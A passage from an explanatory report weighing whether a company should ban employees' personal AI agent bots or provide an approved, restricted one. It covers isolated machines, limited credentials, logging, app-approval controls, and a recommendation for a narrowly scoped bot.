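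The best argument for an approved bot is that employees may use one even if the company bans it, as TechTarget says. With an approved bot, the company can choose the machine, limit the credentials and keep the logs. It can also list vetted skills, so employees don't have to judge strangers' code themselves. IMDA similarly says the aim is "not to avoid them" but to set clear limits.

The disagreement depends partly on how many employees stop using a bot after a ban and how many move it somewhere the company can't see. None of these sources includes data on this. An approved service could fail in a similar way. If it can't do anything useful, employees may keep their private bots as well, and the company will have to manage both.

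Microsoft allows evaluation on an isolated machine with dedicated credentials, and TechTarget, on the other side of the debate, asks for the same two things. Whether a company bans the bots or allows them, its policy also depends on controlling access to its own systems. A banned bot on a Mac Mini at home can do much less harm if Slack requires an administrator to approve new apps and GitHub refuses personal tokens that the company hasn't authorised. Those restrictions are worth having even before the company decides whether to allow the bots.

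For the hypothetical company, the best choice is probably to replace the present bot with a more limited one. The new bot could work on one repository at a time, in a new environment for each job, without access to customer data or permission to merge code. If nobody is available to maintain it and shut it down at night, a ban is the better policy until somebody is.
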